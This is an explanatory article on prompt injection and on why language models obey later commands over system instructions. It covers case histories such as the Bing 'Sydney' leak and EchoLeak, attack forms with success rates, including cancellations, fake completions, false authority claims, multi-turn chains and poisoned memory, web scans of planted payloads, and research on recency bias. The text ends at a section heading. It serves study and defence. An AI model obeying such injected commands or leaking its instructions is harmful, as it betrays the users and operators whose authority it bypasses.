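# How later instructions override system instructions in language models

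## System instructions and the later commands that displace them

A system instruction, or system prompt, is text that an operator places before a conversation with a language model to govern the model's behaviour throughout it. The operator is the company or developer that deploys the model in a product. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, gives a typical example in which an airline tells its customer-service assistant not to discuss the weather, even if a customer asks. A new employee would guess that the airline doesn't want customers to take the answer for official advice about delays.

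Operators use system instructions to set the assistant's house style, which tasks it takes on, what it must keep secret and what it may do with tools such as a mail account or a database. But the model receives the operator's text, the user's requests and any outside documents as a single run of text, and a command near the end can displace an instruction at the start. When an attacker plants the command, the attack is called a prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C notes that the security foundation OWASP ranks prompt injection first among attacks on applications built on language models, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate it.

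### How separate messages become one sequence

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens (words or parts of words) it can take in at once. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, explains that when a ChatGPT conversation outgrows the window, the software trims it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know what was removed. An early request can be lost this way without anyone cancelling it.

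Inside an application, a conversation is a list of messages, each with a role, the declared source of its text. OpenAI uses five roles: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own earlier replies) and tool (output from a program such as a search engine or a mail client). OpenAI keeps the system role for itself and gives operators the developer role, whereas Anthropic's operators write in the system prompt. In both cases, the operator's standing text is a system instruction. The application, not the model, assigns the roles, so an operator can even submit "assistant" messages that the model never produced.

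Before the model runs, software joins the messages into one sequence of tokens. It follows a chat template, which differs from model to model, and puts a role tag before each message to mark its source. The model then estimates how probable each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The operator's rule, the user's question and the outside text all enter that calculation in the same way, as earlier tokens that make some continuations likelier than others. As David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Training can still teach a model to give more weight to some role tags than to others, under a ranking of sources known as an instruction hierarchy.

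The sequence can mix text from different sources, as it did in the search chatbot that Microsoft launched in 2023. For each reply, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the application sent the model the user's prompt, the recent conversation, the top search results and a "metaprompt", Microsoft's word for the system instruction. Microsoft wrote the metaprompt, but the search results came from anyone whose web page ranked well.

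### The mail assistant

Take a mail assistant that a company gives its staff. The system instruction lets it send mail only to addresses inside the company. An employee asks for a summary of the inbox. The assistant calls the mail program, which returns the unread messages, and one of them, from a stranger, contains a command to forward everything to an outside address. When the model starts on its reply, this is the sequence in front of it:

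| Position | What stands there | Role | Who controls the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The rule that mail may go only to addresses inside the company | System | The operator |
| Second | The request for a summary of the inbox | User | The employee |
| Third | A call to the mail program for the unread messages | Assistant | The model |
| Fourth | The unread messages, including the one with the forwarding command | Tool | Anyone who has written to the employee, the attacker included |

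The tool tag on the last item is accurate, since the mail program did return that text, but it doesn't show who wrote the text. The attacker needs only an email address to write to, not an account with the company or access to the model.

The stranger's command and the operator's rule form an instruction conflict, which occurs when no single reply can satisfy two instructions in the same input. If the model forwards the mail, the result is an override, a conflict in which the model follows a later instruction that had no authority to replace the earlier one. The employee's request conflicts with neither instruction, so the model could both summarise the inbox and forward it, and the employee might read the summary without noticing that the mail was forwarded.

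If the stranger's email instead asked the assistant to forward everything to a colleague inside the company, the operator's rule would permit it, so there would be no conflict and, strictly, no override. But a model that complied would still be following instructions from someone with no right to give them. The term "prompt injection" covers both cases.

### When the later instruction should win

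Later instructions often replace earlier ones, and usually they should. If a user asks for a summary in French and then decides English would be better, the assistant should write it in English. Under OpenAI's rules, an instruction lapses when a later message at the same level of authority contradicts it or makes it irrelevant. An instruction that conflicts with a higher level does not count, however late it comes. The levels run from OpenAI's own rules through the developer down to the user. Tool output and quoted text have no authority unless a higher level grants it. OpenAI revised the document that sets out these rules in August 2026, and the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* do not include a change to this ranking.

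Under this rule, the later of two conflicting instructions takes precedence if both are at the same level, but order doesn't matter between levels. A model that always followed the earliest instruction would not follow commands in the stranger's email, but it would also frustrate an employee by ignoring the correction to a mistyped date.

Delegation makes it harder to tell which instructions carry authority. If an employee writes "do whatever Anna asks in this morning's mail," Anna's mail gains the employee's authority, up to the limit of what the employee may ask, even though its text has not changed. Anthropic notes that operators usually write in the system prompt, but they can also insert text into the conversation and grant users as much trust as they have themselves. A message saying that the rule on outside mail no longer applies would therefore sometimes be true.

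Deceptive commands exploit the possibility that an operator has changed its instructions. They falsely claim authority or a change of circumstances. For example, a stranger may send an email disguised as a notice from the IT department, or one saying that the company lifted the restriction an hour ago. The wording may be identical to that of a genuine notice, so the model cannot tell from the text whether the operator made the change. To guard against impersonation of Anthropic itself, Anthropic's guidance is that Claude should assume by default that it is not talking with Anthropic and be suspicious of unverified claims to the contrary. When a user shares an email, Claude should take note of any instructions it contains without following them directly.

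A user can override a system instruction without deceiving the assistant. If the employee openly asks the assistant to send the summary to an outside accountant, and the assistant sends it, the employee has displaced the operator's rule without the authority to lift it.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is direct when the user types the hostile command, working against the operator. It is indirect when an attacker hides the command in content that the model retrieves, as with the stranger's mail, and the user is then normally the victim. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept of indirect injection, observing that earlier work had assumed the user was the attacker.

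Greshake and colleagues listed several ways to deliver the hidden command. An attacker can put it on a web page that a search will turn up, put it in a code repository, or send it by email. A user may also copy text from a website and paste it into a chatbot without noticing the command inside. This case falls between the two kinds because the attacker's words then appear under the user's tag. The researchers were particularly worried about assistants that both read and send email, because an injected command could spread like a computer worm, with each compromised assistant emailing it to the next.

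Jailbreaking is related to prompt injection, and writers often confuse the two. A jailbreak tries to get a model to produce content that its maker trained it to refuse, typically by setting up a fictional scene in which the chatbot has no restrictions. It needs no operator and no outside document. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes the two by what they disguise. A jailbreak disguises a malicious request as a harmless one, while a prompt injection disguises the user's input as a system-level instruction. The press uses the terms more loosely, and Vice described role-play that breaks a chatbot's rules as direct prompt injection. The distinction matters for the mail assistant because forwarding mail is an ordinary act that no maker would train a model to refuse. It is wrong here only because of who asked for it, so training a model to avoid harmful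 content does little to prevent it.

### The first public cases, 2022 and 2023

The early cases involved GPT-3, a model that OpenAI rented out to developers before ChatGPT existed. In *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the security company Preamble says it privately reported the weakness to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and received an acknowledgement within half an hour. Preamble made the report public on 22 September, after the data scientist Riley Goodside had publicly demonstrated the weakness on 11 September. Goodside told GPT-3 to translate a text into French, and the model abandoned the translation when the text told it to write something else. It did so even after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain such tricks and that the model must not fall for them.

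The computer scientist Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection" the next day. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) traced it to developers adding the user's text to the end of their own instruction and sending GPT-3 the joined string. The name comes from SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the database the command and the typed text separately, and Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he had "no idea how to reliably beat" it.

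In between, on 15 September, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work. Users quickly got it to repeat gibberish, disclose its initial instructions and threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, published in November 2022, Perez and Ribeiro measured how often two kinds of attack succeed. Goal hijacking makes an application print text of the attacker's choosing, and prompt leaking makes it reveal its own instructions. They attacked 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page with simple handmade inputs. The attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker asked) was 58.6% for goal hijacking and 23.6% for prompt leaking.

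Small details of the attack affected these success rates. Putting ten separator characters before the attacker's command raised the success rate of goal hijacking from 43.6% to 58.6%, though twenty did no better than ten. Rewording the request raised the success rate of prompt leaking from 2.9% to 23.6%. Goal hijacking succeeded 70% of the time when the target phrase was harmless, and still succeeded 49.3% of the time when the phrase was a call to kill all humans.

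Perez and Ribeiro also compared five GPT-3 models. The attack succeeded 58.6% of the time against the most capable, text-davinci-002, and 13.8% to 30.5% of the time against the others, which they took as a sign that the problem might worsen as models improve. Five related models from one company are weak evidence of a trend, and the rise is uneven, since the attack succeeded less often against the mid-sized Curie model than against the smaller Babbage. The result does rule out the assumption, held at the time, that better models would lose the weakness on their own.

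In February 2023, days after Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot to testers, the Stanford student Kevin Liu got it to recite its system instruction, according to The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"*. The instruction gave the chatbot the codename Sydney and told it not to disclose the name. Willison (2023) reproduced part of the text, including a line telling the chatbot to refuse anyone who asked to see or change its rules, because they were "confidential and permanent". Liu's later messages overrode that line along with the rest. He then persuaded the chatbot that it was in "developer override mode", which existed only in his messages, and obtained further internal details.

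Chatbots make things up, and The Decoder cautioned that the whole disclosure might be invented. But Microsoft confirmed that the rules were real, BGR reported, and described them as part of an "evolving list of controls". Fortune (2023) quoted the company's explanation that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature it had begun testing in India in late 2020. Microsoft did not confirm the output formats and other details from the supposed override mode.

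Liu's direct injection exposed Microsoft's instructions to the chatbot but harmed no user. Greshake and colleagues tried indirect injection on the same chatbot, which could read and summarise the page a user had open through a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser. They found that the model followed instructions on the page even when the user could not see them.

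## Forms of the attack: how the commands are ordered

The stranger who writes to the mail assistant can put his text only in the tool result, which the model reads after the operator's rule and the employee's request. He can't edit those, but he can choose how his command relates to them. He can just add it, write as if the earlier instructions had lapsed, or write as if the assistant had already carried them out. A more patient attacker can spread the command over several messages, or leave it somewhere the assistant will read later.

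Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, wrote the basic case as a formula. An application sends the model *s* ⊕ *x*, where *s* is an instruction, *x* is data, and ⊕ means placing one text directly after another. The attacker has a different task, with instruction *s′* and data *x′*. He cannot change *s*, so an attack is a procedure *A* that turns *x*, *s′* and *x′* into altered data. The model receives *s* ⊕ *A*(*x*, *s′*, *x′*), and the attack works if the model performs the attacker's task instead of the application's. In their running example, a job applicant adds a line to a CV instructing the screening program to answer yes. The attacks they tested differ only in what the attacker puts between the original data and his own instruction.

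### An added command and an explicit cancellation

In the simplest attack, the command directly follows the ordinary text. The stranger's email ends with a request to forward the inbox, with no claim that the company's rule has lapsed. The attack succeeds if the model treats the request as another task, and fails if the model treats it as part of the email and correctly reports it in the summary.

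Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat an operator's instruction as data. Liu and colleagues repeated the application's instruction after the data as a reminder. GPT-4's score for summarising text that contained no attack fell from 0.38 to 0.24, because the model summarised the reminder along with the text.

A serious attack can stay close to this plain form. EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosed in 2025, let an attacker extract private data by sending an email that nobody had to click on. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) describe the email as a set of routine steps that appeared to address its human recipient. That wording got it past Microsoft's filter.

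In an explicit cancellation, the attacker puts a sentence before the command telling the model to disregard what came earlier. Perez and Ribeiro's paper takes its title from this form. If the model accepts the cancellation, the forwarding command is the only instruction left, so there is no conflict to resolve. In one variant, the attacker says that the conversation is starting over. In another, the attacker cancels instructions that come *after* the injected text, because some applications repeat their rule at the end. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, attribute the success of such overrides to the model's tendency to follow the most recent command.

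A cancellation stands out because people writing ordinary mail have little reason to tell the reader to disregard earlier instructions. A filter can therefore search for the phrase, but such filters also catch newsletters and articles about prompt injection.

### A false signal that the first task is finished

In a fake completion, the attacker writes an answer to the first task into the data and puts a new command after it. The stranger's email would contain what looks like a finished summary of the inbox, followed by the request to forward it. The attacker does not need to cancel the employee's request, because the assistant appears to have completed it, and the next request after a completed task normally starts a new one.

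To write a convincing false answer, the attacker has to guess the task. A fake summary looks out of place if the employee asked the assistant to find an invoice. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by using a generic statement that the task was complete. A genuine reply would also appear under the assistant's role tag, while the false answer sits inside a tool result, so a model that relied on the tags would have reason to discount it.

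Liu and colleagues tested the forms of attack against ten models available in 2023. They used seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation, and tried every pairing of an application's task with an attacker's task, including the same task for both, which gave 49 combinations. They scored each attack from 0 to 1 by how well the model did the attacker's task. This score understates the danger where a model is poor at that task. GPT-4, for example, scored only 0.41 on summarisation when asked to do it directly.

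*Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques* (2024) gives attack success rates for the same forms on three small open models, with and without a "sandwich" defence, in which the application repeats its task after the data. In the table, the GPT-4 scores come from Liu and colleagues and the Llama 3 percentages come from this later paper.

| Form | What follows the genuine data, in order | GPT-4, score out of 1 | Llama 3 8B, success rate | Llama 3 8B, task repeated after the data |
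|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command | New command | 0.62 | 10.6% | 0.5% |
| Separator | Line break or similar character, new command | 0.66 | 88.3% | 49.6% |
| Cancellation | Cancellation, new command | 0.65 | 53.4% | 9.4% |
| Fake completion | False answer, new command | 0.70 | 75.3% | 7.3% |
| Combined | Separator, false answer, separator, cancellation, new command | About 0.75 | 86.0% | 21.3% |

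On GPT-4 the extra pieces added little because the plain command already worked most of the time, even though Liu and colleagues put the application's instruction under the system tag and the data under the user tag. The plain command rarely worked on the small Llama model, but adding only a separator raised the success rate more than eightfold. Qwen2 7B, another small model, followed the plain command 92.5% of the time and each of the other forms at least 95.9% of the time. How well a form works therefore depends heavily on the model, and the combined form worked best on GPT-4 but not on Llama 3.

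Repeating the task makes the fake completion attack much less effective, presumably because the supposedly finished task appears again in the model's input. On Llama 3, the attack's success rate fell by nine-tenths. On Qwen2, it fell from 100% to 34.2%, which would still be far too high for an assistant with access to a company's mail.

Across all ten models, the combined attack scored 0.62 on average. Liu and colleagues also compared each reply with the one the model gave when asked directly to do the attacker's task, and the average match was 0.78. Larger models tended to be more vulnerable, with a correlation of 0.63 between size and score. The researchers suspected this was because larger models follow instructions better, a concern Perez and Ribeiro had raised a year earlier. The models are old and the attack wording was fixed, so these scores are not an estimate of how today's assistants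 would fare.

### A claimed update or a higher priority

A cancellation is an instruction to drop earlier instructions. A claimed update adds a reason, such as a false statement that the company has lifted its restriction. The attacker might instead assert that their instruction outranks the operator's, that the operator's rule stands but does not cover this case, or that the model has already agreed. In each version, the operator's rule remains unchanged in the model's input, and the attacker disputes whether it still applies.

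A false claim of this kind can also be about what must happen first. In the best-known attack in AgentDojo, a test suite that researchers often use to measure whether AI agents resist injection, the attacker writes an urgent message that appears to come from the user and claims that the attacker's task must be finished before the real task can begin. The original request stays in force, and the assistant may well complete it afterwards, in which case the user sees the expected result.

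Damianakis and Psounis distinguish social engineering, in which the attacker makes a claim in ordinary prose, from structural spoofing, in which the attacker adds a false role tag to the same claim. The two need different defences. Separating data clearly from instructions helps against the false tag, but a plain sentence from someone claiming to be an administrator contains no false formatting to detect.

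Claims of this kind are most likely to fail when the model, or a program around it, can check them against another source. An operator who wants to change the rule can edit the system instruction, so an assistant has good reason to doubt a change that arrives by email. Liu and colleagues assumed that the attacker cannot see the application's instruction, so he may claim to cancel a rule that was never in it.

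### Chains over several turns and commands stored for later

The attacks so far each fit into one message, but an attacker who can hold a conversation may not need to contradict a rule openly until the last step. Suppose an employee wants the inbox summary to reach an outside accountant. The employee asks for the summary, then for a version that a reader outside the company could follow, then for a draft email containing it, and finally for the assistant to send the draft. The first three requests break no rule. By the fourth, the sequence already contains three helpful replies from the assistant, and sending the draft looks like the natural way to finish the task.

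Damianakis and Psounis classify such chains as appeals to commitment, the pressure people feel to stay consistent with what they have already agreed to. They think models learn the same tendency from human writing. In a 2024 contest to extract a secret from guarded chatbots, winning teams began with harmless questions and built up context over several turns. Some asked for only a character or two of the secret at a time.

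A chain needs an attacker who can reply. The employee can, but the stranger, who has only one email in the inbox, usually can't. A filter that reads messages one at a time will find very little in a chain. But the last step is still an email to an outside address, so a check on the recipient would stop it regardless of what came earlier in the conversation.

The attacker can also delay the effect of his command. Some assistants keep notes between sessions, or read files that anyone in a team can edit. His email can ask the assistant to record a standing preference for sending copies of summaries to an outside address. Nothing leaves the company that day. A week later the employee asks for a summary, the application loads the saved note, and the model receives what looks like the user's own preference. If the application loads its notes at the start of a session, the attacker's text comes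 before the employee's request, so the override no longer depends on coming last.

*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024), a test suite for agents, plants instructions in an agent's memory using the five forms that Liu and colleagues defined. Ahmed and colleagues describe a similar attack in which the attacker plants a document in a chatbot's knowledge base through an ordinary channel, such as a product review or a support ticket. The document can be there long before anyone asks a relevant question, and it then reaches every user whose question retrieves it.

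Storing the command makes the attack harder, because the assistant must save it, later retrieve it, and then obey it. The delay also gives the operator time to inspect what the assistant has saved. According to Damianakis and Psounis, vendors generally tell their models to give no authority to notes that the software saved automatically, but that helps only if the model can still distinguish those notes from other text.

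### How PIAtlas classifies the constructions

Researchers had already produced dozens of schemes for sorting these attacks, many of them by what the attacker wants or by how the text arrives. Damianakis and Psounis built their taxonomy, PIAtlas, around how the attacker constructs the text. They held the request fixed, using an email assistant that should send meeting notes to an outside address, and asked what else an attacker could change. They arrived at six parts of the text and made each a class:

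- Instruction manipulation changes the instruction itself, and covers both plain commands and cancellations.
- Structural spoofing changes the apparent source, and includes the fake completion, because it imitates the assistant's own words.
- Obfuscation makes the text harder for a filter to read, for example by encoding it.
- Social engineering supplies a reason to comply.
- Scenario framing places the model in a fictional role or world.
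- Output coercion dictates the form of the reply, for instance by forbidding a refusal.

These classes are divided into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. A claimed update belongs to the first class if it asserts a higher rank and to social engineering if it cites an authority. Chains and stored commands have no class of their own because the researchers treat turns and memory as means of delivery and classify each piece of text delivered that way separately.

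The researchers then used a language model to label 8,663 attack templates. The first author labelled 300 of them without seeing the model's answers, and the two agreed closely, scoring 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With only one human checker, though, it is unclear whether other people would have classified the templates the same way. The researchers also reviewed 44 earlier schemes with 1,488 categories and found none that required a seventh class.

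Templates from research benchmarks were fairly simple. Nearly all contained some instruction manipulation, and the median template combined two classes. Structural spoofing appeared in 35% of them, against 76% of a sample of templates from LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adapt to its defences. Social engineering appeared in 29% of the benchmark templates and 67% of the contest ones, and obfuscation in 5% and 69%. Only about 2% of distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and the 2024 secret-extraction contest succeeded, so these shares show how often attackers tried each technique, not how often it worked. Still, testing a defence only on benchmark attacks leaves out much of what a determined attacker would try. Common agent benchmarks, including AgentDojo, cover two to four of the six classes.

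### What scans of the web have found

In April 2026, Google and the security company Forcepoint each published evidence of injections on live websites. For *AI threats in the wild*, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages a month. The archive contains mostly static pages from the English-speaking web, including blogs, forums and comments, but little social media because it skips pages that require a login.

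Google's team first searched for well-known phrases, such as those that tell a model to ignore its instructions or that address any AI reader. Most matches were research papers and articles about prompt injection. The team then used Google's Gemini model to check whether the suspicious text belonged to the page around it, and people reviewed the results.

Many of the commands that remained were jokes, such as a hidden request that AI assistants change their tone. Some site owners asked for useful context in AI summaries of their pages, while others wanted assistants to promote their business over competitors. Some commands were meant to keep AI agents away, and one lured them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number were meant to steal data, and several were meant to delete the files on a user's machine.

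Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It published the percentage without the counts, so the rise could reflect a modest number of pages. The attacks were crude. Google did not find significant use of the data-theft methods that security researchers had published in 2025, and it thought most of the destructive commands came from individuals running experiments or pranks. It expects the attacks to grow in both scale and sophistication.

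*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani, describes ten live pages that Forcepoint's monitoring had flagged for similar phrases. One gave an AI agent step-by-step directions to pay $5,000 through PayPal. Others were meant to obtain a secret access key, delete what looks like a backup folder or steer donations to a payment link. Several relied on claimed authority, including an invented copyright ban that would stop the assistant from answering questions about the page. Most hid the text from human visitors, in code comments or in type too small and faint to see.

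Sewani calls all of these authors attackers, which is probably too strong. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes several of the examples as fairly innocuous. One page contains instructions to credit its author and to include the word "cows" in the summary. The page with the request for an access key also contains an instruction not to reveal a "flag", the usual name for the prize in hacking contests, so it may be part of an exercise.

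Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the two reports and notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Sewani adds that finding the same templates on several sites suggests organised tooling, but the templates would also match if site owners had copied a well-known example from one another.

Neither report covers how common injections are across the web, but *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and found over 12,000 injections, according to Damianakis and Psounis. That is roughly one per 100,000 addresses.

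Google and Forcepoint both began their scans by searching for stock phrases, so they were most likely to find explicit cancellations and commands addressed openly to an AI. The first filter would have missed an email like EchoLeak's, which used neither, and a fake completion without a stock phrase. The scans can show that crude commands are common among those people plant on the web, but not that subtler ones are rare.

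They also count planted commands whether or not an assistant obeyed them. The closest evidence of a mail assistant obeying such commands comes from a laboratory. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a later Forcepoint test that sent ordinary and doctored emails through a summariser with no safeguards. The testers decided in advance what would count as success, and the hidden command took over the summary in every run.

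## Why the most recent instruction tends to win

Models often follow a command planted in an email over the operator's rule at the start of the input, even though the command carries no authority. Researchers call the tendency to follow the last of several conflicting instructions the recency effect, and the tendency to follow the first the primacy effect. Training may teach models to prioritize the latest request. The opening text may also lose influence as more text follows it, and models may follow a later command because it fits the immediate task better. These causes can act together, which makes them hard to separate, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

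### Training on conversations in which the latest request counts

Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant by instruction tuning, in which they train it on example conversations with the replies they want. Users in these conversations sometimes change their minds, and the right reply follows the newer request. A model could get every such example right by following the last instruction, without learning the narrower rule that the speaker also needs the authority to replace the earlier one. The two rules give different answers only when someone without authority speaks last, as the stranger does in the mail assistant's inbox. If the training examples contain few such cases, training does little to teach the model the narrower rule.

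*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures how models handle such cases, using 3,538 examples in nine tasks. Two tasks concern formatting rules, three are language tasks such as extracting verbs from a text, two ask the model to guard a password, and two involve output from tools. The ranking it tests puts system messages first, followed by the user's current message, the conversation history, and tool output. A program scores every reply.

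The researchers ran each task in three settings. The reference setting puts all the instructions in one user message to test whether the model can do the task. The aligned setting splits the same instructions across separate messages without any conflict. The conflict setting adds a lower-ranked instruction that the model can't follow along with the higher-ranked one. For example, the system instruction is to list the verbs in the user's text, and the user's instruction is to translate the text into Spanish.

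All 13 models did much worse in the conflict setting. GPT-4o, the best of them, scored 91.9 out of 100 in the reference setting, 91.0 in the aligned setting and 70.0 in the conflict setting. Llama 3.1 70B scored 92.3, 78.8 and 14.0, and no open model resolved more than 48% of the conflicts. In most of the failures, the model carried out the lower-ranked instruction. Adding a paragraph to the system message that explained the ranking barely helped. It raised Llama's conflict score from 14.0 to 17.1 and lowered GPT-4o's score on the language tasks from 71.7 to 65.7. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't describe today's assistants, but the differences between conditions still show where in a conversation a conflict lowers scores the most.

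One of the formatting tasks tests this directly. The system message sets a rule, an earlier exchange between user and assistant follows, and then comes the user's current message. Zhang and colleagues moved the conflict from one part to another and compared accuracy, averaged here over six of the models:

| Rule the model should obey | What conflicts with it | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | Average of six models |
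|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the system message | Nothing | 86.8 | 69.5 | 79.6 |
| In the system message | Part of the earlier exchange | 78.1 | 57.2 | 68.9 |
| In the system message | More of the earlier exchange | 73.2 | 35.9 | 59.5 |
| In the system message | The user's current message | 28.6 | 6.3 | 17.7 |
| In the user's current message | The earlier exchange | 86.6 | 84.7 | 84.2 |

Accuracy fell by about 20 points when the earlier exchange conflicted with the system message, and by another 42, to 17.7, when the current message did too. But when the current message contained the rule to obey, the models averaged 84.2, close to the 85.9 in the reference setting. A habit of following the latest message would produce both the 84.2 and the 17.7, because it is correct when a user revises an earlier request but wrong when a user contradicts the operator.

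Zhang and colleagues attribute the 84.2 to instruction tuning, which they say typically trains models to follow the most recent instruction when a user changes a request. They didn't test this explanation, and outsiders would find it hard to test because few developers have described their training data for system prompts, as *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) points out. The comparison between models offers some indirect support, because OpenAI had trained its models to rank instructions by source and GPT-4o had the best conflict scores. But GPT-4o differs from the other models in many other ways.

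Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) showed in *Lost in the Middle* that training can create a recency effect. They trained small GPT-2 and Llama models from scratch on lists of 64 items. Models trained to repeat the last few words of a list, a task that required later words more often, recalled the end of the list best. Models trained to repeat the whole list tended to start from the beginning, and GPT-2 models trained on both tasks recalled the two ends better than the middle. Since the same architectures behaved differently depending on the training task, the training caused the difference. Recalling words is much simpler than following instructions, however, so the experiment makes it plausible that training causes recency effects in assistants but doesn't confirm it.

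Instruction tuning can't fully explain this either, because models favour recent text before they receive any. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) examined GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Phi-2, and found that the weight on the most recent words grows from layer to layer. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo are plain text predictors with no chat training. In ordinary prose the last few words usually predict the next one best, so a preference for them is useful. Chat training would then add to an existing tendency.

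### The weakening influence of the opening prompt

A language model draws on its earlier input through a mechanism called attention. For each new token, each of the model's many attention heads gives every earlier token *j* a score sⱼ and converts the scores into weights:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The head then passes on an average of the information stored at those tokens, weighted by aⱼ. The weights always add up to 1, so any weight that new text gains comes from old text. If a head weighted all tokens equally, a prompt of *P* tokens followed by *t* more would get *P*/(*P* + *t*) of the weight. A 100-token system instruction would get half the weight after 100 further tokens, 10% after 900 and 1% after 9,900.

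Real attention heads don't weight tokens equally, so this is only a rough guide. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of a chatbot different system prompts, let them talk for eight rounds, and tested at each round whether one of them still followed its own prompt. Llama 2 70B gradually stopped doing so. It even began to act on the other chatbot's system prompt, which it had never seen and could only have picked up from the other's messages.

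Researchers found that in one attention head of a smaller Llama 2 model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If the head had weighted all tokens equally, the share would have declined steadily. The researchers proposed that text from the other speaker draws attention away from the prompt because it is unlike what the model would write itself. They note that attention and compliance fell together, which does not show that one caused the other.

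To test the link between attention and compliance, researchers changed the attention directly. If the system prompt's share of attention was π, they replaced it with π to the power *k*, where *k* is below 1, so that with *k* = 0.5 a share of 1% becomes 10%. This improved compliance with the system prompt in long conversations but somewhat lowered accuracy on a general-knowledge test. Repeating the system prompt before user messages also helped, and in later rounds it worked better than changing the attention.

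Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured more precisely how a prompt's influence fades. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same text, and compared the model's internal states along that text, so any difference had to come from the prompts. The difference shrank roughly as *t*^(−α), where *t* is the length of the text and α was between about 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers of trained models. Each doubling of the text therefore removed about a third of the remaining difference. The difference shrank more slowly in untrained networks with the same architecture, so training makes the prompt's influence fade faster.

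Under two technical conditions, the theorem limits the difference to at most a constant times *P*(log *t*)^(*L*−1)/*t*, where *L* is the number of layers. Xiang acknowledges that the constant is so large in trained networks that the bound is uninformative at the lengths tested. The experimental evidence matters more here. Xiang added a bonus to the attention scores of the prompt's tokens, which grew with the logarithm of the input's length to offset their shrinking share of attention. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, this greatly slowed the fading of the prompt's influence. Applying the same bonus to a stretch of text just after the prompt slowed it much less, so the effect came largely from attention to the prompt itself.

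Xiang then tried a half-strength bonus on a chat model with a system prompt telling it to answer only in French. Over 2,048 tokens, Qwen2.5-0.5B stayed entirely in French in 31% of samples without the bonus and 94% with it. For a model three times the size, the bonus raised the share from 84% to between 94% and 100%. A constant bonus of the same average size worked as well on the larger model, so the gain came from extra attention to the instruction, and the logarithmic formula added nothing. The bonus also raised the share of the larger model's outputs that drifted into talking about the instruction in their second half, from 19% to at least 56%, partly because the test forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended.

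The result was weaker in conversation. Xiang had the larger model write a story over eight turns while a user asked for each new chapter in English, with 32 conversations per condition. The model kept to French throughout in 78% of conversations without a bonus and in 84% to 91% with one. The largest gain was about four conversations out of 32, and Xiang describes the differences as trends rather than significant effects.

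These tests show that a lack of attention to the prompt can cause a small model to stop following it. They don't show that this lack of attention determines which instruction a model follows when two conflict, since the French test contained no competing instruction and the English requests in the longer test never asked for English replies. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than current assistants have. A prompt can also keep its influence through the text the model has already written. Xiang found that the prompt's language remained detectable in freely generated text even as its trace in the model's internal states faded, because a reply that begins in French tends to continue in French. The same tendency to continue in the manner of earlier text may help explain why a badly formatted earlier reply hurt accuracy in IHEval.

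Evidence from longer conversations generally fits the distance explanation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises later studies in which compliance fell with conversation length across several model architectures. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, found that resetting the user's constraints midway restored accuracy to its starting level. Accuracy then fell faster than before the reset. Under equal weighting, it should have fallen more slowly, because each new message makes up a smaller share of an already long conversation.

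The distance between instructions explains much less when the input is short. In IHEval's single-turn formatting task, the user's message directly follows the system message. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell from 85.6 to 49.5 when the two conflicted, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 82.9 to 14.3. Adding an earlier exchange that agreed with the system message lowered the six-model average by only 4 points. A stranger's email can be just as close to the operator's rule, so an attacker doesn't need a long conversation for a later command to override the rule.

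### Relevance to the task at hand

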